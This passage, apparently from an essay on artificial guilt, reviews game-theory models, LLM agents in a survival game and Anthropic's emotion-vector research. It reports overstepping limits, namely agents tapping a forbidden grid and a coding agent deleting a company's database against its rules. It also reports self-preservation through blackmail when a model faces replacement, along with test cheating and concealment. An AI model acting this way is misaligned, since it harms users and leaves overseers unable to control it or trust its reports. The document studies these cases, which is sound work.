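If the software's estimate had included both deaths and the governor had allowed them, guilt would not have risen, since the actual damage would not have exceeded the estimate. Even without that condition, two deaths within the permitted limit would add only 1.5 points on a mission of medium importance, compared with 39 for two unexpected deaths and no damage to buildings. In the convoy simulation, the governor treated the possible deaths of the people in the taxi as acceptable. If the bomb killed only them, the adaptor would add no guilt unless an operator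 criticised the attack. Gaita's Dutch woman, by contrast, felt remorse even though she had known the danger.

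## Simulated agents that punish themselves

Arkin's helicopter could not lose its guilt variable, because its designers had built it in. It is puzzling that guilt evolved in people, because those who feel it seem to be at a disadvantage. They suffer, accept punishment and make amends, while somebody who never felt guilty could keep whatever he gained by cheating. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) gave a version of Arkin's variable to simulated agents, which tend to copy whichever behaviour scores best. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) extended the model to agents that deal only with their neighbours.

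In both models, guilt is a counter and a deduction from a score. Neither paper claims that the agents feel anything.

### The game

The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose two farmers can each help with the other's hay. A farmer who helps loses 1 point, and the other gains 2. The table shows one farmer's score.

| | The other farmer helps | The other farmer stays at home |
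|---|---|---|
| He helps | 1 | −1 |
| He stays at home | 2 | 0 |

Each farmer scores more by staying at home, whatever the other does. But they get 1 point each if both help and nothing if both stay at home. Most of the simulations have ten rounds with the same partner, so an agent that gives up some points early has time to earn them back.

Each agent has a guilt level that starts at zero and rises by 1 when it defects. Once the level reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can pay a guilt cost, *γ*, to bring it down by 1. The payment represents self-punishment, and the partner gains nothing from it. Cimpeanu and colleagues used only the two extreme thresholds, so an agent either pays after its first offence or never pays. They compared six strategies:

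- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect and never pay.
- Non-social reformers defect in the first round, pay for it, and cooperate from then on.
- Non-social repeat offenders defect in every round and pay each time.
- Social reformers and social repeat offenders behave like the non-social kinds, except that they do not pay for defecting against a partner that defects without paying. A social reformer with such a partner also goes on defecting.

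A social agent has to find out whether its partner is sorry. Pereira and colleagues deduct nothing from the agent's payoff for this, but Cimpeanu and colleagues deduct a social cost, *γ*ₛ.

After playing, an agent may copy another agent's strategy, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is how much more the other agent scored. It therefore copies an agent with the same score half the time, and an agent that scored 2 points more 88% of the time.

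### Why an agent that always pays loses

Suppose the guilt cost is 2 points and a non-social reformer meets a defector.

| Round | Reformer | Defector | Reformer's points | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, then pays 2 | Defects | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 |
| 3 to 10 | Cooperates | Defects | −8 | 16 |
| Total | | | −11 | 18 |

When two non-social reformers play each other, each scores 7 points, losing 2 in the first round and gaining 1 in each of the other nine. But a defector scores 18 against a reformer. Against another defector, a defector scores 0 and a reformer scores −11. Defecting therefore scores more against either type, so defectors take over in a population where any agent can meet any other. Pereira and colleagues found that this happened regardless of how many points agents lost to guilt.

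A social reformer avoids this problem. It still scores 7 with another social reformer, but against a defector it neither gives up points nor cooperates, so both score 0 if finding out about the partner is free.

To compare two strategies, the researchers add up what each scores against itself and against the other. In a large population, the strategy with the higher sum is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it. Let *b* be the points gained by being helped, *c* the points lost by helping and Ω the number of rounds. A social reformer scores (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*) − *γ* against another reformer and 0 against a defector, while a defector scores 0 against both. Reformers therefore have the advantage if *γ* is less than (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*), which is 9 points in the example.

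Guilt can also be too cheap. A repeat offender pays *γ* in every round, and a social reformer takes the payment as a sign of guilt and starts to cooperate. If the payment costs less than helping would, the repeat offender does better to go on paying, much as some parents in Haifa may have found a small fine cheaper than being on time. Social reformers therefore have the advantage over both defectors and repeat offenders only if

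*c* < *γ* < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*).

In the example, the guilt penalty has to be between 1 and 9 points. An agent that commits several offences before it punishes itself has less time to benefit from reforming, so a threshold of three offences lowers the upper limit from 9 points to 6.

In the simulations, which had 100 agents, social reformers succeeded over a narrower range. They were the most common kind of agent for guilt costs between about 1 and 1.5 when the benefit of being helped was twice the cost of helping, and between about 1 and 5 when it was four times the cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues explain that high guilt costs cause trouble even within these limits because plain cooperators get along with reformers without ever incurring the guilt cost of a first offence. The cooperators gradually replace the reformers, and defectors then exploit the cooperators.

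Deducting points for social awareness creates another weakness. A social reformer loses *γ*ₛ points once with a partner of its own kind but in all ten rounds with a defector, so it now has an advantage over defectors only if *γ* + 11*γ*ₛ < 9. If guilt deducts 2 points (*γ* = 2), finding out about the partner must deduct less than about 0.64. Even then, non-social reformers do slightly better than social ones because they avoid that deduction. Once non-social reformers have replaced the social ones, defectors can invade, and social reformers can then displace the defectors.

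### Agents with neighbours

Because few people deal equally with everyone, Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed 900 agents on a square lattice, a grid where each has four neighbours, and 1,000 agents on scale-free networks, where most agents have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Agents played with and copied only those they were connected to. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results from the last 100,000 steps over at least 30 runs.

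| Population | Benefit of 2 points | Benefit of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Social guilt does best at a guilt cost of about 1, if the social cost is small; non-social guilt does not evolve | The same pattern, with more cooperation |
| Lattice | Social guilt dominates at guilt costs from about 1 to 8, if the social cost is 0 or 0.1 | Cooperators dominate over a wide range of costs; social guilt dominates when the guilt cost is high |
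| Scale-free | Similar to the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at a social cost of 0.5 | More cooperation than on the lattice; non-social guilt is common at all the costs tested |

On the lattice, some non-social reformers also survived at social costs of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, for middling guilt costs.

A simplified calculation shows how neighbours can protect non-social guilt. Suppose a straight border divides a grid between non-social reformers and defectors. A reformer at the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours, while the defector opposite has one reformer and three defectors. With a benefit of 2 points and a guilt cost of 2, the reformer scores 7 with each fellow reformer and loses 11 to the defector, for a total of 3 × 7 − 11 = 10. The defector scores 18, so the defectors tend to advance. If the benefit rises to 4 points, the reformer scores 25 with each fellow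 reformer, for a total of 3 × 25 − 11 = 64. The defector scores 36, so the reformers tend to advance. A plain cooperator in the reformer's position would score 80, which helps to explain why cooperators do well on the lattice when the benefit is high.

The result for non-social guilt matters most for the old view of morality, because non-social guilt seems closer to the human feeling. The woman who went to the lake would not expect her guilt to depend on whether her neighbour feels guilty about his own broken promises. Cimpeanu and colleagues defend the social version by arguing that guilt about harming someone makes sense only if that person meant no harm and would feel guilty too. Their argument fits two people who are cheating each other, but it fits Gaita's remorseful killer badly, since he can feel remorse without knowing whether his victim was considerate.

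### Faked guilt

Social guilt works only if agents can tell who is sorry. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), Pereira, Han and Lopes treat an apology as an honest expression of guilt. The models described so far make the same kind of assumption, because no agent in them can show guilt without lowering its own score. An agent that could do so would score 18 against a social reformer, the same as a defector scores against a non-social one.

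In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) allowed for such fakers. Their agents also play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but with 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for cooperating together, 1 each for defecting together, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each round there is a 95% chance of another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Agents do the opposite of what they intended in 1% of rounds.

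A single mistake permanently ends cooperation between two agents that play grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone agent plays the same way, except that it apologises after defecting by mistake, giving up some of its payoff to do so, and forgives a partner that apologises. A faker deliberately defects and then apologises every time, and its apologies convince others with a fixed probability.

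A faker loses far more points to apologies than a guilt-prone agent does, because it defects more often. If each apology takes away 0.4 points, a faker that apologises after every defection loses nearly 8 points in a game of 20 rounds. A guilt-prone agent defects by mistake only about once in five such games, so it loses an average of 0.08 points a game.

Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures of strategies to see how often guilt-prone agents took over. When fakers convinced others 95% of the time, guilt-prone agents did best if whoever apologized lost 0.4 points. When fakers succeeded 90% of the time, the best loss was 0.2 points. When they succeeded even less often, any loss only hurt the guilt-prone agents. Guilt-prone agents also did better if fakers lost more points for apologizing than they did, as might happen if people demanded larger amends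 from somebody who did not seem sincere.

English judges, who have trouble recognising remorse, face something like the first of these situations. The model supports relying on deeds that require sacrifice, provided that the sacrifice is equally hard for all offenders.

A population of defectors is also stable in this model, because a few guilt-prone agents among them do worse than the defectors. The model is therefore better at explaining how guilt can last once it is common than how it began.

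### Guilt or an entry fee

Cimpeanu and colleagues' results, like Arkin's variable, do not depend on the word "guilt". A social reformer defects once, reduces its own payoff, and then cooperates with partners that cooperate or reduce their own payoffs too. The lost payoff could equally be described as an entry fee to a club whose members help one another. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare their guilt-prone strategy to a secret handshake, by which agents recognise whom to cooperate with.

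They accept the objection that an organism can be altruistic without feeling guilty, but reply that guilt is known to lead people to apologise, make amends and avoid repeating the offence. If this behaviour benefits the person who feels guilty, evolution will tend to favour guilt. They add that someone who expects to feel guilty may refrain from cheating a partner who would have retaliated, or may stick with a risky joint project that eventually benefits them.

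This is a reasonable account of why internal sanctions persist, but the results depend on which strategies the modellers include. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out the grim trigger and tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Both resist defectors without losing any payoff to guilt, so social guilt faced weaker competition than it might have. When Rosenstock and O'Connor added the grim trigger to their simulations, it helped guilt-prone agents if apologising took little from their payoff, but replaced many of them if it took a lot. Cimpeanu and colleagues' agents also never make mistakes, whereas guilt in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model is mainly useful for recovering from them.

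The modellers also decide what counts as wrong, which in these games is always defection. Mutual cooperation is always better for both players. Two firms that secretly agree to keep their prices high are playing the same game. Each could gain by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does, and the payoff table leaves out their customers. A manager who felt guilty about breaking the agreement would be a more reliable conspirator. The models could explain why his guilt persists, or why Huck's guilt towards Miss Watson does, as well as they explain the woman's guilt about the hay.

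### A penalty taken from happiness ratings

Evolutionary models test a range of guilt penalties to see which survive. An engineer who wants a program to act as if it felt guilty has to choose a single penalty. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, a preprint from August 2026, Mehta and Shah tried to derive that penalty from people. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

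The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely results. Sometimes they chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few trials they rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness by 1.118 points more when they had made the choice themselves, and used this number as the weight of guilt.

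They then trained pairs of programs on a similar task. When a program chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average, they multiplied the shortfall by the weight and subtracted the result from the chooser's reward. Suppose the lottery pays each player 30 or 0. If the chooser wins 30 and its partner gets 0, the shortfall is 15 and the penalty is about 16.8, so the chooser is left with a reward of 13.2. If the partner also wins, there is no penalty. Like Williams's lorry driver, the program is worse off only if things turn out badly, though unlike him it chose to take the risk.

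| Weight of guilt | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the size of a moral penalty better than a designer's guess, but the close match with people is weak evidence for this. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16. As the paper acknowledges, the estimate is far from statistically significant (p = 0.44). The weight also began as points on a happiness scale, but Mehta and Shah used it to multiply losses in a lottery, and the two scales may not correspond. They trained each version only once and tried no weight above 1.118, so a larger one might have matched people even better.

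Guilt also lowered the programs' earnings in this task. Pairs with no guilt earned an average total of 22.7 per game, and those with the human weight earned 18.4. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, guilt can lead to later cooperation that makes up for the lost earnings, but here it only makes the programs more cautious.

### Guilt messages for language models

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave a guilt variable to agents run by large language models. Four copies of the same model had to survive 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a forbidden grid that yielded 10 units. The agents were told that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it would harm people. Even in the version with the least power, all four could survive if they divided the battery equally.

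Use of the grid ranged from almost never to constantly among the 11 models tested. For two of the heaviest users, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, Mohammadi and Yavari added a guilt variable called "cortisol", which rose after each use of the grid. Above a threshold, the program told the model in its next input that it felt guilty and had "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A "satisfaction" variable produced similar messages after cooperation. With these variables added, the share of turns in which agents used the grid when power was scarce fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini and from 60% to 13% for Qwen.

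These figures compare simulations that used the messages with simulations that had no intervention. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried putting the moral and emotional directions into the original instructions. In another version, they stored a record of each offence and the guilt that followed. The table shows the average number of times the four agents used the grid per simulation.

| Power available | Model | Directions in the instructions | Messages after the act | Messages and stored record |
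|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gemini | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Medium | Gemini | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| High | Gemini | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The messages alone made a large difference only for Qwen when power was scarce. When power was plentiful, ordinary instructions worked better than the messages for both models. The stored record helped in every case, but for Gemini with plentiful power it worked less well than ordinary instructions.

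Mohammadi and Yavari report that models given only the instructions sometimes planned to use the grid and make amends afterwards. Such a model accepts guilt in exchange for using the grid, much as some parents in Haifa may have accepted the fine. They argue that sending the message only after the offence prevents such planning. The argument is strongest for a first offence, because after that the model can see from the stored record what to expect. Yet the record reduced offences further, to about one use of the grid per Qwen agent when power was scarce. If the offences were evenly spread, each agent behaved much like the reformers in the evolutionary models, which defect once and then stop.

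The agents also apologised and gave power to one another. Mohammadi and Yavari say the models discovered this behaviour without explicit instruction, but a message about an impulse to correct a mistake is close to an explicit instruction. Because the program wrote these messages and inserted them from outside, their effect is not evidence about the emotion representations that researchers have found inside some language models.

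## Language models that apologise

Language models sometimes admit fault even when nobody has given them a guilt variable. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent that can write and run code for a user, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Cursor was using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, one command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. Reservations disappeared, and some rental firms could find no record of people who had come to collect a car.

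PocketOS's engineers then asked the agent about the rules it had broken. *It took 9 seconds* (Business Today, 2026) quotes its reply at length. The agent cited an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them, and added that deleting a database was far worse. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given.

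*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) calls the agent's reply an apology, although the reply in Business Today does not include the word "sorry" or mention the customers. The reply is quite good as an incident report, but as an expression of remorse it is as absurd as the cry about the social contract in Gaita's parody.

### What the confession was evidence of

The reply shows that the model could compare its command with the rules afterwards, but not that it had considered them beforehand. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, as saying that both Cursor's standard instructions and his company's own rules had failed. The rules were therefore already in the model's input, and it could recite them without ever having cared about them.

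The agent's account of its motives is weaker evidence. A language model generates an explanation by continuing the text of the conversation, so it may infer a plausible motive from the record much as an outsider would. The published accounts also differ on what the agent was trying to do. Business Today reports that it misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", while Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to solve it on its own. Both accounts rely largely on what Crane said.

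The confession could have changed what the agent did later in the same conversation, or in later conversations if somebody had saved it among the agent's instructions. But talking to a model does not normally alter the model itself, so Claude learned nothing general from the confession. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, destroyed it, and announced that it was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. These cases show that one agent's admission does not protect other users. They do not show an agent relapsing after it had confessed, because they involved other users and at least one involved another model.

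The practical lesson of the PocketOS case was about permissions. Techzine explains that the agent used an access key that was meant for a limited purpose but let it do almost anything. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. An instruction in a prompt is a norm that an agent can break, just as a driver can ignore the school's no-parking sign. A key without permission to delete anything would have stopped the agent, as the barrier stops cars.

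### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives reasons to deny that any such confession could express remorse. He starts with three people who rely on outside help. Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. If they stop, his father will probably die and his organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage. Charles takes his car to a garage and follows the engineer's advice.

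Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly. If the advice turns out to be wrong, each can tell himself that he made a reasonable choice with the information he had. Sparrow thinks Adam has no such comfort. If Adam comes to believe that his father should have lived, he will feel remorse for his own decision, not the app's.

From this contrast Sparrow builds an argument with roughly these steps:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who cannot hand it over to anybody else.
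2. A decision can belong to someone in this way only if it makes sense to suppose that he might feel remorse about it.
3. It makes sense to attribute remorse only where people can tell real remorse from false, and no amount of output from a machine would let them do so.
4. Therefore a machine's decisions are not moral decisions *for the machine*, and it cannot be moral.

Sparrow says this will hold "for the foreseeable future", but adds that he struggles to imagine it ever changing. In the meantime, the people who design or use a machine make all the moral decisions and bear the responsibility. Crane's response fits this view. He consulted lawyers and blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making the connections safe.

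### Whether moral decisions are personal

Sparrow is surely right that Adam cannot pass responsibility to an app. But Sparrow also accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that nobody can make a decision right just by approving of it. So a machine might reach the right answer about Adam's father even though the question is not a dilemma for the machine.

Some moral decisions also belong more to an office than to the person who holds it. A judge should give a burglar the same sentence a fair-minded colleague would, whatever her own life history. She is still answerable for the sentence, as Sparrow would insist, but her reasoning can be as impersonal as Brian's.

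Sparrow thinks that moral advice, too, depends on who gives it, because an adviser's life lends weight to her words. The same sentence can be profound when a wise person speaks it and banal on a tea towel. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare pairs of short explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Philosophy students wrote one explanation in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. Before they knew this, participants rated GPT-4's answers better on almost every measure, including the virtue and trustworthiness of the writer. When the researchers told them that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict.

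Sparrow could reply that the participants were crediting an imagined writer. That is probably true, but it makes his distinction harder to apply, because people reading moral advice on a screen may not notice that no living person wrote it.

The ten acts came from the moral and conventional breaches that Aharoni had earlier used with prisoners. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4 separates morality from convention, because the researchers asked the model only why each act was or was not wrong. They did not ask whether an authority could make the act acceptable, which is the central question in Turiel's task. A current model would probably give the standard answers about hitting and pyjamas, but that would prove little, since psychologists have published those answers for decades and language models learn from published text.

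### Following norms without remorse

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that a machine might follow moral norms without any moral feelings. Hart's swindler, who has duties but no guilt, gives this reply only limited support, because he is a human whom other people hold responsible. Sparrow denies that anyone can hold a machine responsible. He notes that Hellström disputed this in 2013, and answers that such critics have too thin a notion of responsibility. A machine can be responsible if that means only that correction can change what it does, but Sparrow thinks it must also make sense to say that guilt has blighted the agent's life or that forgiveness has transformed it.

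Researchers can separately measure how well machines follow norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into simulated places such as a café or a clothing shop. The model controls a newcomer with a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Six to ten agents share the place, and all of them are subject to a norm that nobody has explained to the newcomer. The norm might forbid using one of the doors or require people to queue in a zigzag. A red X that everyone can see marks any agent that breaks the norm, and the newcomer loses points for its own breaches.

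The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then test the newcomer in new situations and count a success only if it reaches both its goals without breaking the norm.

| | Successful tests in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

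The human figure overstates human performance, because it takes the best performance on each of 25 norms, while the models faced all 50. Comparing the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. The model usually follows a norm once told what it is, so the main difficulty is finding out the norm. But even when told, it failed in about one test in eleven, and Cursor's agent also failed despite knowing its rules.

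The models learned mostly from their own breaches, less from other agents' breaches, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule go unpenalised, but gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself. Human participants said they had relied either mainly on watching others or on both observation and their own experience.

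Li and colleagues chose arbitrary norms so that the models could not recall them from training. This makes the norms more like customs than moral norms, because nobody is hurt if the queue is straight. The only reasons to comply are the red X and the lost points, so a model that learns under these conditions is responding to external sanctions.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict internal sanctions. They collected 450 everyday breaches, such as a colleague taking credit for someone else's work. For each breach, at least three of 871 Americans said what the offender would feel, and how family and close friends, acquaintances and strangers would feel and act. Six language models answered the same questions.

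The models predicted the offender's feelings fairly well. People expected shame about 19% of the time and guilt about 22%. The three commercial models predicted shame 13–17% of the time and guilt 19–27%, while the three models whose weights are publicly available overestimated both. The models were worse at predicting how other people would react. About 60% of the time, people expected strangers to do nothing, but the models predicted too much gossip and confrontation. They also largely missed the shame and guilt that people expected in an offender's family and friends, who may feel implicated in what he did.

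Rai and colleagues conclude that the models portray a more punitive society than people do. They compared the models with people's expectations rather than with observed reactions, and they acknowledge that people may overestimate how harshly others react. Still, a model that exaggerates condemnation and omits shared shame would be a poor adviser for someone wondering whether to own up to his brother.

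Sparrow could accept both sets of results. He allows that machines can act with better or worse consequences and with more or less respect for people, but he denies that this makes them moral. If the woman in the village sent a robot to bring in her neighbour's hay while she went to the lake, for example, the robot might do the work perfectly and her neighbour might be satisfied, but the robot would be keeping a promise that she had made.

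People would be safer and better treated if the machines they dealt with reliably followed moral norms. Whether such a machine's conduct should be called "moral" depends on whether the word describes only what someone does or also what doing it means to them.

### Words, faces and remorse

Sparrow's claim about output rests on an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Sparrow says that people see grief in a face rather than infer it, and have reason to doubt it only in special circumstances, such as at the theatre. A machine lacks the face and the shared life that make such trust possible. If it expressed remorse, people would doubt whether its words matched anything inside it, and the difference between true and false remorse would eventually lose its meaning.

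Judges' difficulty in recognising remorse weakens part of this argument. Sparrow could answer that judges at least know what it would be for a defendant to be sorry. But people also accept apologies in letters from strangers they have never seen. They believe these letters partly because they know that a human wrote them, and they know from their own case what humans can feel. If knowledge about the writer can support trust in the words, knowledge about a machine might too, provided it came from somewhere other than the machine's own words.

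Saying that nobody could be justified in attributing remorse to a machine is different from saying that the machine has none. Sparrow connects the two claims by arguing that a term has no application where people cannot tell true cases from false ones. Anyone who thinks a feeling can exist without being detectable will reject this step. Sparrow's position is also hard to test, because he suspects that if a machine ever did earn people's trust through its expressions and its place in their lives, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

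### Emotion representations in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its developer, Anthropic. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to particular emotions.

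They began with 171 words for emotions and had Claude write stories in which a character felt each one, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. If **m**ₑ is the average for one emotion and **m** the average across all of them, the vector for that emotion is

**v**ₑ = **m**ₑ − **m**.

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

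An invented example with two emotions and two numbers shows how the method works. Suppose the activations average (5, 1) for stories about guilt and (1, 5) for stories about calm. Subtracting the overall average, (3, 3), from the guilt average gives the guilt vector, (2, −2). To measure guilt in a new passage with activations (4, 2), researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 4 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 4. A passage with activations (2, 4) scores −4. Researchers can also "steer" the model by adding some of the vector to its activations while it runs. Adding half of the guilt vector to (3, 3) gives (4, 2), which raises the score from 0 to 4.

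In one check, researchers gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The model was apparently responding to what the number meant.

The steering experiments are the most important part of the study. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no honest solution. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study,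 also reports that reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail. We would call this a loss of inhibition in a person, although feeling nervous about an act is different from feeling guilty about it.

The study covers guilt only briefly, with "guilty" as one of twelve emotions in its initial checks. The vector for "guilty" makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely. The researchers tested it on a message from a user who went to a party and forgot their mother's birthday, so the guilt in that test is the user's rather than Claude's. The behavioural experiments in Anthropic's summary concern desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, and don't test whether guilt makes the model own up, repair damage or avoid repeating an offence.

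Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. They state that this does not imply the model has any subjective experience. They found that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the words the model is currently reading or writing. They found no lasting neural state that recorded the assistant's mood, although the model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation.

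### Emotions or situations

A vector that corresponds to stories about guilt may be detecting something simpler than guilt. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried to identify emotions in stories without using a language model's activations. He gave each word a fixed list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it, then averaged the numbers for each story. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 that another researcher had generated with the same instructions, including a ban on naming the emotion. The averages picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of the test stories, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common emotion.

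A story can avoid the word "guilty" and still be full of words that often appear near it, so reading an emotion from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model represents the emotion itself. Barenholtz accepts that his method cannot reproduce the Tylenol test, where the words stay almost the same, or explain the steering results.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes a rival explanation of the steering, in which a model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anybody is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories partly represents the situation. Adding the "desperate" vector would then make the model represent itself as running out of options.

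Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell once it settled on a trick that made the problem trivial. The "satisfied" vector rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction makes little sense here because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly think they have succeeded, so this is only weak evidence against the emotional reading.

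Steering a language model towards paranoia or perfectionism made it less likely to take destructive actions, while steering it towards positive emotions made such actions more common. Perfectionism is a character trait, not an emotion, and what it shares with paranoia is better described as a careful, risk-aware approach to the task than as a feeling.

Peiris proposes to decide between the explanations by looking at episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Anthropic had analysed those episodes with another method, which finds patterns in activations without starting from a list of emotions, and found patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors did not respond during the same episodes, they would be missing what mattered most. These episodes would also be a good place to look for guilt, since a person might well feel it while covering something up.

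The two explanations may be closer for guilt than for other emotions, because human guilt is itself a response to a kind of situation, having done wrong. Unlike someone who merely recognises that situation, a guilty person is hurt by it and wants to put it right. Steering could show whether a representation of guilt leads a model to make amends, but not whether anything hurts.

### Whether inspection answers Sparrow

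Sparrow wrote about output, and activations are a different kind of evidence. In experiments on cheating, Anthropic's researchers added the "desperate" vector to Claude's activations. Claude sometimes cheated more while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

Inspecting a model's internals could in principle distinguish two identically worded confessions. In one, a representation of guilt would be active, and suppressing it would stop the model from offering to restore the lost data. In the other, suppressing it would have no effect. Sincere and empty apologies would then differ, at least in how they come about, and Sparrow thought machines could not sustain any such difference.

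Finding the guilt vector active during an apology would still not show that the model was remorseful. The same vectors respond to a user's feelings and to those of a character in a story, so the guilt vector would presumably also be active if Claude were writing a murderer's confession for a novel. Anthropic describes the assistant as a character that the model plays, much as a method actor would. Sparrow named the theatre as one of the few places where people have reason to doubt the feelings they see, and on Anthropic's account a language model is always playing a character.

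Inspecting a model also cannot give it the kind of life that Sparrow thinks remorse requires. Gaita's Dutch woman still called herself a murderess years after she had sent the fugitives away, whereas the emotion vectors in Claude can change from one phrase to the next.
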